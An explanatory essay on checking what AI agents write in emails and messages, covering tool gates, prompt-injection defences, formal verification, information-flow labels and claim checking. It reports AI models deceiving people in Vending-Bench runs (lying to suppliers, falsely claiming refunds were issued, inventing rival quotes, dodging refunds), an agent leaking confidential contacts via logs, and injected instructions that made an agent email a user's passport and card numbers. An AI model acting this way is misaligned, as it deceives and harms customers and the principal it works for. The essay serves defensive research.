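# Checking what AI agents write to people: free-text messages as agent actions

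## What a message-sending tool does and what a checker can see

AI agents are language models that act by calling tools, which are pieces of software that look up an order, pay an invoice or send an email. Much of the work companies give them is writing to people through email, chat, support tickets and public posts. A message can mislead its reader or pressure them into a choice. It can also commit the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, to something the principal never agreed to.

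Software can check an agent's actions before they take effect. It does this fairly well for payments, bookings and database changes, but much less well for the wording of an email, because of the way a tool receives its instructions.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how a model uses tools. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments and their types. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which contains the tool's name and a value for each argument. The developer's application, not the model, executes the code and passes the result back to the model, which then continues. The developer can therefore add a gate, a program that allows or blocks each call before it runs.

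How much a schema restricts an argument depends on the argument's type. The guide's sample weather tool takes a unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit", and a location, which can be any string. A call with any other unit fails. Developers can turn on strict mode, as OpenAI recommends, to make the model's calls reliably match the schema, but strict mode doesn't constrain what a string means.

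A tool for sending email, `send_email(to, subject, body)`, takes three strings. The schema can require `to` to have the form of an email address, but it usually requires only that `body` be text.

### A refund request, answered four ways

A shop uses an agent to answer its support email. A customer asks for a refund on a $120 order that arrived 45 days ago. The shop's written policy allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery and exchanges up to 60. The agent looks up the order, reads the policy and calls `send_email` with the customer's address, the subject "Your order" and one of these bodies:

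- The correct refusal: "Our policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. Your order arrived 45 days ago, so we cannot refund it. You can still exchange it."
- The false report: "Your refund has been issued. The money should reach your card within a few days."
- The promise: "I am sorry about the trouble. We will refund you in full."
- The slanted email: "Good news, you can still exchange your order, and we pay the postage! Only a few are left in stock, so I would pick a replacement today."

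The report is false because nobody has refunded anything. The promise makes no claim about the past, but it is a problem because the customer may hold the shop to it. Even if every statement in the slanted email is true (the shop does pay the postage and stock really is low), the email leaves the customer's question unanswered and hurries them towards the option that lets the shop keep the money.

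The four calls differ in a single string, and all of them pass the same schema.

Developers normally handle this by putting rules about wording in the agent's prompt. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of sellers and buyers played by language models, gives a service agent instructions that are close to the shop's case. The agent may deny a refund when the request falls outside the return window, but it must not state any return period, condition or cost that isn't in the written policy. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, has a retail policy with both a rule about speech and a rule about action. The agent must not make up information that neither the user nor the tools provided, and it must get an explicit yes from the user before it cancels or returns an order. In the prompt, both rules are instructions that the model may follow or break, but only the rule about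 the explicit yes is easy to turn into a gate.

### The envelope and the body

A message call has two parts. The envelope is every argument except the free text: the recipient and, in tools with more features, the channel, thread, attachments and send time. The body is the free text the recipient reads, including any subject line. A gate can decide the following questions exactly.

| Check | What the gate compares |
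|---|---|
| The recipient is on a list | `to` against a stored set of addresses or domains |
| The reply goes to the original sender | `to` against the sender's address on the ticket |
| There is no attachment | the attachment field, which must be empty |
| The agent sends at most n messages an hour | a counter that the gate keeps |
| The message is short enough | the number of characters in `body` against a maximum |
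| The message contains no forbidden string | `body` against a stored set of words or patterns |

Each of these checks gives a definite answer, the same on every run, and requires no judgement about language. The checks on length and forbidden strings do read the message body, but only as a sequence of characters. If the shop bans the word "refund", the gate stops the correct refusal along with the false report and the promise, but lets the slanted email through.

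Such checks are useful on the envelope. *Environment Steering* (2026) writes one as a line of policy code that requires the recipient field of an email call to equal the recipient named in the user's task. A call that fails goes back to the agent with an explanation and a request to try again. Sometimes a developer can do without the check. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. The shop's application has the customer's address on the ticket, so it could insert the address itself and offer the agent a reply tool with no `to` argument, which would prevent the agent from writing to the wrong person.

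Recipients matter so much because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides commands in a web page, file or email that the agent will read. An injected command often tells the agent to send data or money to the attacker. One defence is to track provenance, meaning the sources each piece of data came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent reports whether each argument's value came from the user's prompt or from a particular tool's output. Contact lists count as trusted sources, unlike incoming emails. One layer of the system allows a sensitive value only if it is on a list of known values and came from a trusted source. The paper acknowledges that the provenance records cannot be fully trusted on their own, because the agent supplies them itself.

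In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how well a gate can enforce a policy with rules of this sort. Their system turns a written policy into rules, each of which specifies the tools it guards and a condition that software can evaluate. The gate tests the condition using only tool results and the user's own messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer. On an airline customer-service benchmark, the gate reduced the share of the agent's state-changing calls that broke the encoded policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. Most of the refusals came from the rule that the user must confirm first. The authors work for the company that owns the system and have not released it, but they used public benchmarks and printed every rule they enforced, so an outsider can check at least part of the work.

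In a test on office chat, a rule set that let the agent write only to targets the user had named stopped every attack. It also cut success on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because ordinary work there involves passing things on to channels and colleagues that the agent learns about from the messages. The shop's success rate should fall much less, since its agent replies to the person who wrote in, whose address is in the ticket.

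Yu and colleagues write that their gate "governs tool calls, not text." One condition in their vocabulary does look inside a message, for web links that the user never mentioned, but the gate does not check the rest of the text. In one run on travel tasks, the agent followed an injected instruction and emailed the user's passport and credit-card numbers to an address that the user had named in the request. The gate allowed the email because the recipient was legitimate. The written policy did not forbid it either, because it restricted such details only when the user had not named the address.

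### A rule turned into verified code

A gate is only as good as its rules, and a rule that someone has translated from a policy document into code may contain mistakes. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to rule these out by proof. The developer states a rule in plain language. A language model writes a Python function that returns allow or deny, together with a list of conditions that the function has to meet. A validation stage then searches the rule for ambiguities and puts them to the user, or settles them by a plausible default if no user is available. Next the system generates test cases and revises the function until it passes them. The last stage is a program verifier called Nagini, which tries to prove a statement of the form

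`{pre} policy {post}`

This means that if the conditions in `pre` hold when the policy function starts, the conditions in `post` hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model receives the verifier's error report and revises the code. This repeats up to a fixed number of times.

The instructions to the model include a sample rule, "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses", though the experiments test other rules. A function enforcing it would compare the domain of each recipient's address with the company's own and deny the call on any mismatch. The condition to prove is that the function never returns `allow` when any recipient has an outside address. A verifier can settle this because the rule concerns only the `to` field. The shop regularly emails people outside the company, so its version would instead restrict the agent to the address on the ticket. Even if the proof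 of that version were flawless, all four refund emails would pass, because the rule checks only where they are sent.

The experiments support the approach. On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, the average success rate of attacks on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 51.9% to zero, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged directly whether the agent was complying with the policy, also reduced attack success to zero, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added the stages of their system one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification, so the gain seems to come from having precise policy functions, whether or not they are verified. The proof adds assurance that the function meets its stated conditions, but the user still has to confirm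 that those conditions match the rule's intended meaning.

The proof also doesn't cover one step at run time, in which a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the arguments of the policy function. If the model misreads the data, a correct function returns a wrong verdict. For a rule about recipients, the developer can avoid this problem by taking `to` straight from the tool call. The developer can't do this for a rule such as "never promise a refund that the policy excludes", because the function would need an argument like `promises_refund`, and a model would have to supply its value by interpreting the message body. The proof would cover only what the code does with that value.

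### Checking the output instead of the model

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave, so some AI safety proposals leave the model unverified and have a gatekeeper check each output before it takes effect.

Banking tests by Yu and colleagues show the appeal of such a gate. They compiled three rules once and enforced them on two unrelated models. Without the gate, injected commands achieved the attacker's goal in 46.5% of attack runs with one model and 44.1% with the other. With the gate, they never did, although both agents still issued the attacker's call in about four runs out of ten, and the gate blocked it every time. The gate did let through some payments prompted by the injected commands, to payees the user had paid before, in 2.8% and 7.9% of runs. Yu and colleagues favor such a gate because it does not depend on the model's self-restraint, which may vanish when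 the operator changes models.

A gatekeeper can check a bank transfer easily because the transfer consists almost entirely of a payee and an amount, which software can compare with a record. Most of an email's effect on its reader comes from the body, which is free text and harder to check this way.

The gate in *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) checks calls that change records, such as refunds and cancellations, against the order data the agent has retrieved. It does not check what the agent writes to the customer. One of the paper's transcripts shows the consequence, though the paper includes it to illustrate something else. A simulated customer wants to return a tablet and get the refund on a credit card. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file. The agent writes "I'll refund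 $989.70 to your Mastercard ending 2732" and asks for confirmation, which the customer gives. The agent then calls the refund tool, and the gate correctly blocks the call, but the customer has already accepted the offer. They call the refusal "ridiculous" and settle for the gift card, and the benchmark gives the run full marks.

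## Why a valid call does not show that the message is safe

The obvious remedy for the tablet case is to add the missing rule and have the gate check messages as well. For some messages this works. For many others a gate cannot give the assurance it gives for a refund call, and the reason takes three steps:

1. To prove that an action is safe, a checker needs a stated property that the action should have and a model that links the call's arguments to that property.
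2. A message does harm through what its reader understands, believes and then does.
3. Nobody has a model of readers good enough to support such a proof.

If so, a gate can prove facts about the message's envelope and where its text came from, but not how the text will affect the reader. Each step of this argument faces a serious objection, and the argument largely fails for one kind of harm, the leak of confidential data.

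### What a proof needs

Suppose a checker has to prove that a call `a` is safe. Write `s` for the state of the world when the agent makes the call, `M(a, s)` for the set of outcomes that a model allows, and `P` for the property that every outcome should have. The checker has to show that

`P(o)` holds for every `o` in `M(a, s)`, for every `s` that fits the known facts.

If `P` is "the email goes only to the address on the ticket", the model is trivial, because `P` concerns the `to` argument directly. If `P` is "the account never falls below zero", the model is ledger arithmetic. If `P` is "the customer does not come away with a false belief about the refund", the model has to represent what the customer would believe after reading the message.

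In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a research programme for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's outputs change the world, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Without a world model, they note, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what the outputs bring about. A gate that compares `to` with an address on a ticket needs no world model, and it establishes nothing about what happens after delivery.

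### The words, the act and the effect

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker performs at once. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as promising, warning or ordering. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering them, such as persuading, alarming or reassuring the hearer.

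The reply "We will refund you in full" is a string that software can copy, count and search. By sending it, the agent also makes a promise on the shop's behalf. That promise may lead the customer to drop a dispute with the card company, or to spend the $120 before it arrives.

Software cannot tell from the text alone what act a message performs. The words "We will refund you in full" can be a promise, but they are not one in the sentence "The courier told you 'We will refund you in full', but that was a mistake." Whether they are a promise also depends on circumstances, such as the agent's authority to grant refunds. Austin thought that an act like warning succeeds only if the hearer takes the words in the right sense. The message's effect on the customer also depends on what they already believed, how closely they read, and how badly they need the money.

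A promise that binds the shop is harmful as an act, while pressure is harmful through its effect on the customer. A false report is harmful in both ways, because the agent says something untrue and the customer believes it.

Security researchers often separate what a model writes from what it does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a security company, calls harmful chatbot output a content failure and a harmful action by an agent an authorization failure. The defences it surveys address authorization failures. The distinction does not hold for an agent that writes to people, because an email that promises a refund is both content and an action in the same call.

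### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

People who call a message unverifiable may have quite different obstacles in mind, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes people have not agreed on what the property to be checked means. The slanted email hurries the customer towards an exchange, but there is no agreed point at which a nudge becomes pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but verification would then require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the model, which is difficult when its workings are opaque. People also disagree about whether borderline cases count as harm. A rule that an AI system must never lie raises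 similar problems.

The shop can settle a disagreement about what "pressure" means by making a decision, but not by collecting more data. It could forbid its agent to mention stock levels, a narrower rule that is easier to test than "no pressure". Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such stand-ins tend to fail once a system optimises against them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. An agent whose developer rewards it for keeping sales may find ways to hurry customers without mentioning stock.

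In other cases, the property to check is clear, but the checker lacks a fact it needs. For example, a gate can verify the claim "Your refund has been issued" only if it queries the payment system and compares the claim with the record. Some facts are not in any record, such as what a colleague told the customer on the phone.

The remaining obstacle is the reader's reaction. Even with every term defined and access to every record, the shop cannot know beforehand whether this customer will take "I would pick a replacement today" as friendly advice or conclude that a refund is impossible. A narrower rule or another database query does not help much, and the three-step argument depends on this obstacle.

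### Blocking whatever the gate cannot clear

A gate can block a message without interpreting it. The developer can have it block everything it cannot show to be harmless, so that blocking a message requires no proof. Dalrymple and colleagues call safety conditions of this kind conservative, because meeting them is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so some harmless outputs will fail. If the condition is strict enough, the lack of a model of readers no longer matters, because no message with a doubtful effect reaches anyone.

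Blocking calls that break a security policy can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate tasks. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. A basic agent running GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the chat tasks and 98.8% of the banking tasks. When the researchers blocked every call that broke their policies, it completed 20.0% and 37.5%, even though none of these runs included an attack. The policies covered only where data came from and who could receive it. A rule that allowed only text with a provably harmless effect would block almost everything an agent might send.

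Blocking can also do harm. The customer who asks for a refund on day 45 has 15 days left to exchange the order. If the gate holds back the reply and nobody reviews it within those 15 days, the customer loses the exchange too, which a correct refusal of the refund would have prevented. Blocking by default suits messages where a mistake would do serious harm and a delay would do little, but most customer support messages are not of this kind.

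### Bounds instead of proofs

A verifier might also provide less than certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound upper bound on the probability that a system violates its specification or, in harder cases, an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation. They admit that people are a problem for this approach, because it seems "dubious" to assume that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate.

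They suggest getting around this by listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to show that the specification holds for all of them, so that nobody has to predict which behaviour will occur. For the shop's emails, the result depends on what goes into the set. If it contains every way a customer might react, it includes a customer who skims the correct refusal, notices the word "refund" and assumes that the money is on its way, so even the correct refusal fails. If the developer leaves careless readers out, the refusal passes, but the guarantee covers only careful readers, and the proof does not show that the shop's customers are careful.

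A probabilistic guarantee weakens as the number of emails grows. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in that model will then meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the shop's model of its readers is wrong with probability at most 0.001 for each email, the guaranteed minimum probability that none of a thousand emails does harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

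The shop would also need evidence for the figure of one in a thousand. Researchers can measure how much messages influence people on average, but an average over past readers does not limit how much a newly worded email could affect one customer. Past records can also become outdated. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the safety record of self-driving cars may no longer hold if human drivers get used to them and drive more aggressively around them. Similarly, customers who learn that an agent writes the shop's emails may start to read them differently or argue with them.

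Critics of formal verification for AI doubt that adequate world models will be available soon. A proof covers only the symbols in a model, so it does not rule out errors in how the model represents the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker thinks proofs that depend on human biology would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker supports verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Human belief is hardly better understood than human biology, so the objection applies at least as strongly to emails.

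Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model gets less reliable.
- An AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, which suggests that good enough models are possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

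The point about assumptions is fair, since a shop that only tests its agent on sample emails also assumes that future customers will resemble the sample. The reply about dangerous plans does not apply well here, because an agent can mislead a customer without being able to predict that customer at all, as happened in the tablet case. Including uncertainty keeps the guarantee accurate but may make it too weak to be useful.

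Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to make proofs and specifications easier to produce. Faster proving would help where a good model exists and the proof is laborious, as with much software, but no such model exists for an email. The two camps disagree mainly about what researchers can achieve in the future, and neither offers a model of readers that a shop could put in its gate today.

### Following data into the message

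A gate can do much better at checking which data went into a message and whether the recipient may have it. The technique for this is information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Software attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as programs copy and combine it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the most common labels, which cover integrity (whether data is trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (whether it is public or secret). Instead of labeling data as public or secret, a system can store the set of people who may read it.

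The first step is to label data at its source. The shop's labels might look like this:

| What the agent reads | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's email | untrusted | the customer and the staff |
| The order record | trusted | the customer and the staff |
| The refund policy | trusted | everyone |
| The supplier's price list | trusted | the staff |

The second step is to carry the labels into whatever the model writes. Nobody can tell precisely which inputs shaped which words, so the system of Costa and colleagues assumes that all of them did. A text counts as untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the text. In set notation, data derived from `x` and `y` has the readers

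`readers(x) ∩ readers(y)`

A reply based on the customer's email, the order and the policy is therefore untrusted, and both the customer and the staff may read it. If the agent has also looked at the price list, only the staff may read the reply.

In the third step, just before the tool call, the gate compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the confidentiality policy, a message may go out only if every recipient is among its permitted readers, so the gate would stop a reply to the customer that drew on the price list, even if the reply mentioned no price. Under the integrity policy, the agent may take a consequential action only on the basis of trusted data, which keeps injected commands from triggering a payment.

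Applied strictly, the integrity policy would stop the shop's agent from answering anyone, since each conversation starts with an untrusted email. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the model that decides which tools to call. The planner receives only the name of a variable containing the text. A separate model without access to tools can read the variable and write a summary or a reply, which goes into another variable. It can also give a yes or no answer to a question, such as whether the email requests a refund. The planner may receive that answer, because one bit is too little to carry a command. When the planner calls the email tool, the decision to send and the choice of recipient are based on trusted data, but the body may be based on untrusted text.

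CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also keeps untrusted data away from the planner. As Narisetty and colleagues describe it, CaMeL tags each value with its provenance and permitted readers, and an interpreter, the program that runs the agent's plan, checks the tags when a value reaches a tool call. They report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 47.6% of the chat tasks with its policies switched on, compared with 20.0% for the basic agent under the same policies. FIDES's rate was still about half the basic agent's rate without the policies.

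These systems determine who may receive which data, provided the labels are right. Narisetty and colleagues consider labelling the weak point. For example, if a user pastes text from a malicious web page into a request, the system treats the attacker's words as the user's own.

Some information can also leak in ways the labels don't track. FIDES restricts direct flows of data, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may infer a little about the secrets that influenced those calls. Its formal model also doesn't cover timing. If the shop answers customers on its fraud list a day late, a customer may draw conclusions from the delay, even though the text contains no secret.

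Information-flow control gives the same verdict for all four replies to the refund request. They can all come from the same three sources, and they go to the same customer, so they have identical labels.

### The right recipient, an outsider's words

An attack can replace the body of a message with an outsider's text while leaving the destination correct. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) lists this as a separate type of attack.

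FIDES can permit a message whose content an outsider has manipulated. Costa and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's three latest emails and sends the summary to a colleague. The recipient is trusted because the user chose them. The model without tools writes the summary, so a command hidden in an email cannot make the planner do anything else. But one of the emails may contain an instruction to produce an empty summary, and the model writing the summary may follow it. The colleague then receives a message from the right person that leaves out everything important. An outsider could also put a false claim into the summary this way, and the colleague would read it as the user's account of the emails.

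Narisetty and colleagues say that what they call text-to-text harms fall outside what Debenedetti and colleagues meant CaMeL to prevent. Typical examples are a misleading summary caused by a poisoned document and an injected instruction addressed to the human user. Narisetty and colleagues expect this gap in protection to grow as people act on more text written by agents.

Costa and colleagues make the same exclusion. They count no successful attacks against any of the agents they tested with their policies switched on, but only after inspecting the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successes and excluding some, including those that change only the text. For example, one planted command makes the assistant tell the user that a place of the attacker's choosing is gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES does not protect against this because the planner still calls the same tools and no confidential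 data leaks.

A stricter policy could allow only trusted text in the message body, though Costa and colleagues expect this to make agents considerably less useful. The software could instead show the user which parts of an answer came from untrusted sources. That might work inside the developer's own application, but a customer who gets an ordinary email from the shop would not see the marking.

A message body can be false even when it is built only from trusted data. An integrity label records where data came from. Costa and colleagues point out that language models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted. If the agent reads a correct order record and then wrongly writes that the refund has gone out, the sentence still has a trusted label.

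### Disclosure

Disclosure is an important exception to the claim that messages do harm through the reader's beliefs. If an agent emails one customer's address to another, the email does harm even if it is accurate, promises nothing and pressures no one. It is wrong because that recipient should not have that piece of data, and software can keep a record of both. Because the principal can state the rule without mentioning the reader's state of mind, disclosure is a separate harm from false statements, unwanted commitments and pressure, and a gate can check for it much more easily.

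A journalist at the news outlet Semafor corresponded with Gaskell, an AI agent handling public relations for a networking event. A team of seven agents was organising the event under the supervision of three people. When the journalist asked which other reporters Gaskell had contacted, it declined to say, calling this "confidential outreach strategy". The journalist then asked for the raw logs of its actions, and Gaskell handed over the names of reporters it had written to and some of their email exchanges. The journalist also learned from the logs that another agent had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

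The agent recognised the secret when the journalist asked for it by name, but not when it was part of a log file. A filter for the phrase "media list" would have had the same weakness. Labels would not depend on how the journalist phrased the request. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, and by that rule an exchange with another reporter is readable only by that reporter and the organisers. A reply that drew on exchanges with several different reporters could go only to the organisers, so a gate would have blocked the agent from sending it to the journalist.

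In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES let the agent email confidential data to an outsider if the decision rested on trusted data alone, on the assumption that the user wanted this. This exception makes sense when a user tells an assistant to forward a contract to a lawyer. It would not have covered Gaskell's reply, because the request for the logs came from the journalist. The student behind the project told Semafor that the agents do not know the difference between public and private conversation. If the emails had been labeled, the gate could have enforced that difference for them.

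## False and misleading statements

A checker cannot use data labels to distinguish the false report from the correct refusal, so it has to compare the email's content with the facts. This comparison works well for a plain report about a refund but poorly for a true sentence that leads the customer to a false conclusion, so each kind of untruth needs its own definition.

### Four ways to mislead a customer

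A false assertion is an untrue statement that someone puts forward as true. If the agent writes "Your refund has been issued" and the shop has issued nothing, the assertion is false whatever the agent's reasons, even if it misread an error from the refund tool.

A lie also depends on the speaker's state of mind. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul holds, roughly, that people lie when they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for its truth. The statement need not be false, so someone who invents a price has still lied even if the price happens to be right.

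It is hard to tell what a language model believes, so counting its lies requires a substitute for belief. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, which tests how well models run businesses, counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it could draw on at that moment) or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this rule, the refund report is a lie if the tool's error message was in the context window, even if the agent overlooked it, so the rule can count carelessness as deceit.

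A true statement can mislead through what it implies. The philosopher H. P. Grice explained how in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which means giving enough information, saying only what the speaker believes and has evidence for, staying relevant and being clear. They then infer whatever would make the remark cooperative, and Grice called this inferred content an implicature. Suppose a customer's order arrived 20 days ago, inside the refund period. The customer asks for a refund and the agent replies, "You can exchange it within 60 days of delivery." That is true, but a cooperative agent would have mentioned a refund if one were available, so the customer concludes that it isn't.

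Grice noticed that a speaker can cancel an implicature, which is something implied but not stated. The agent could add "and you can have a refund instead" without contradicting itself, but adding "and we have issued no refund" to "Your refund has been issued" would be a contradiction.

A misleading omission leaves out a fact that the reader needs. On day 45 the agent might write, "Our policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, so we cannot refund your order." This answers the question correctly but doesn't mention that the customer has another 15 days to exchange the item. Omission and implicature overlap, since leaving out an option can suggest that there is none.

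Saul argues that misleading someone is not in general morally better than lying to them. It also makes little difference to the customer on day 20 whether the agent denied the refund outright or let them infer the denial. But the difference matters greatly for automated checking, because software can check a statement against a record but has no statement to check when the customer only infers the false claim.

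### A simulated business that runs on email

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and tries to sell at a profit. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

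No real supplier or customer received these emails. Each model also had instructions to maximise its money, with its year-end bank balance as the only measure of success.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended its simulated year with an average of $8,018, a record at the model's release in early 2026. Claude World, a site that relays Andon Labs' findings, quotes the model telling one supplier that it was ordering "500+ units monthly exclusively from you". The supplier cut its price by 40%, but the model had bought from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. The model also cited rival quotes for chips, but those quotes appear nowhere in the simulation's data. It told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Inc. describes a $3.50 refund that the model offered and then reconsidered. In its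 review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies.

The behaviour did not follow a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but no longer lied about refunds. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier tactics. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

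Claude Opus 5 also invented competing quotes. Press reports, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), put its total refunds over six Arena runs at $8.54. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. Ignoring a request isn't a false statement, but Opus 4.6 made one when it told a customer that the money had been sent.

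| Model | Average final balance when running alone | What Andon Labs found about its statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | invented competing quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | lied to suppliers and customers |
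| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | cited prices that matched reality |

The balances are averages of five or six runs, and many are uncertain by $1,000 or more, so small gaps mean little. Individual lies did bring financial gains, as the 40% price cut shows. But the most profitable model never lied, so a model can do well at the task without lying.

These results apply to a real shop only to the extent that the models would behave the same way outside a simulation. A model that recognises a simulation might reasonably treat supplier emails as moves in a game, much as an honest person may bluff at poker. Fable 5's remark about the customers gives this reading some support. However, real companies also tell their agents to raise profits, and a model that lies only when it thinks nobody is real will lie to real people whenever it mistakes them for simulated ones. Andon Labs cautions against reading too much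 into one evaluation. The runs do show that current models can make specific, plausible and false business claims without an attacker prompting them, sometimes when they have the correct figure available.

### Checking claims against records

When the correct figure is on file, software can check a message against it. Claim checking means breaking a text into separate statements and comparing each with a source. Min, Krishna and colleagues popularised the approach with *FActScore* (2023), which scores a model-written biography by the share of its individual facts that Wikipedia supports. A shop would check each email against its own records before sending it.

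1. A language model splits the body into claims that make sense on their own. "It arrived 45 days ago" becomes "The customer's order arrived 45 days ago."
2. The model sets aside sentences that state no fact, such as apologies, recommendations and questions. Promises also need separate treatment, because they commit the shop to something in the future.
3. For each claim, the checker picks a record that could settle it, such as the payment system, the order database, the stock count or the written policy, and runs a query.
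4. The checker compares the claim with the result and marks it supported, contradicted or unknown.
5. The gate blocks any email with a contradicted claim. The shop has to decide what happens to the unknown ones.

An email in Andon Labs' September 2026 post is a good test case for a checker. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later it told a competing supplier, "My current supplier charges me: sodas $1.00", which was the discounted price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price. A checker with access to the invoices would have found the $1.35 price, marked the claim as contradicted and stopped the email.

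In another run, on day 200, the same model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what a previous distributor had charged. It also said the distributor had supplied it "for months", when the relationship had lasted about three weeks. Invoices would show that the prices were false, and the date of the first order would show that "for months" was false. But both checks need the right supplier, products and dates, which a model usually has to choose. If that model compares the price of a can with the price of a bottle, it may block a true claim or pass a false one.

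Splitting a text can also change its meaning. "The money should reach your card within a few days" is an estimate, but a model may shorten it to "The money will reach the card within a few days." Even a clear claim such as "Your refund has been issued" may fit one payment status and not another. A payment system might record that the shop has requested a refund, that the bank has accepted it or that the customer has the money, and the shop has to decide which of these counts as "issued".

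The order of events matters as well. If the agent sends the confirmation a second before it calls the refund tool, the claim is still false when the checker looks it up. It will be true by the time the customer reads it, unless the tool call fails. The simplest remedy is for the gate to require a successful refund before the confirmation goes out.

The wording of the question affects how a claim is marked. If a checker asks a model only whether it can verify a claim, a "no" might mean that the record contradicts the claim or that the record doesn't mention it. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) uses two separate prompts, one asking for "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY" and the other for "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". A claim that the model can neither verify nor refute is unknown. If the model both verifies and refutes it, the answers conflict,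 which is a good reason to have a person review the email.

### Translating the email into logic

Some statements cannot be checked against a single record. For example, "We cannot refund your order" follows from both the delivery date and the 30-day rule. A checker can use a language model to judge whether the conclusion follows, but then the verdict depends on the model's reasoning. Researchers have tried to make this step more reliable by having a model translate the text into formulas and leaving the reasoning to a solver, a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together. *CPUNeSy* (2026) traces this division of work to three 2023 systems, Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM.

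Amazon sells such a check for language model output, called Automated Reasoning checks. Bayless and colleagues (2025), most of them at Amazon, describe the two-stage approach in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

In the first stage, a language model turns a written policy into variables and rules, and a person can inspect and correct them. For the shop, `days` could be the number of days since delivery, with two further variables for whether the customer may have a refund or an exchange:

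`refund_allowed ↔ days ≤ 30`

`exchange_allowed ↔ days ≤ 60`

The double arrow means that the two sides are either both true or both false.

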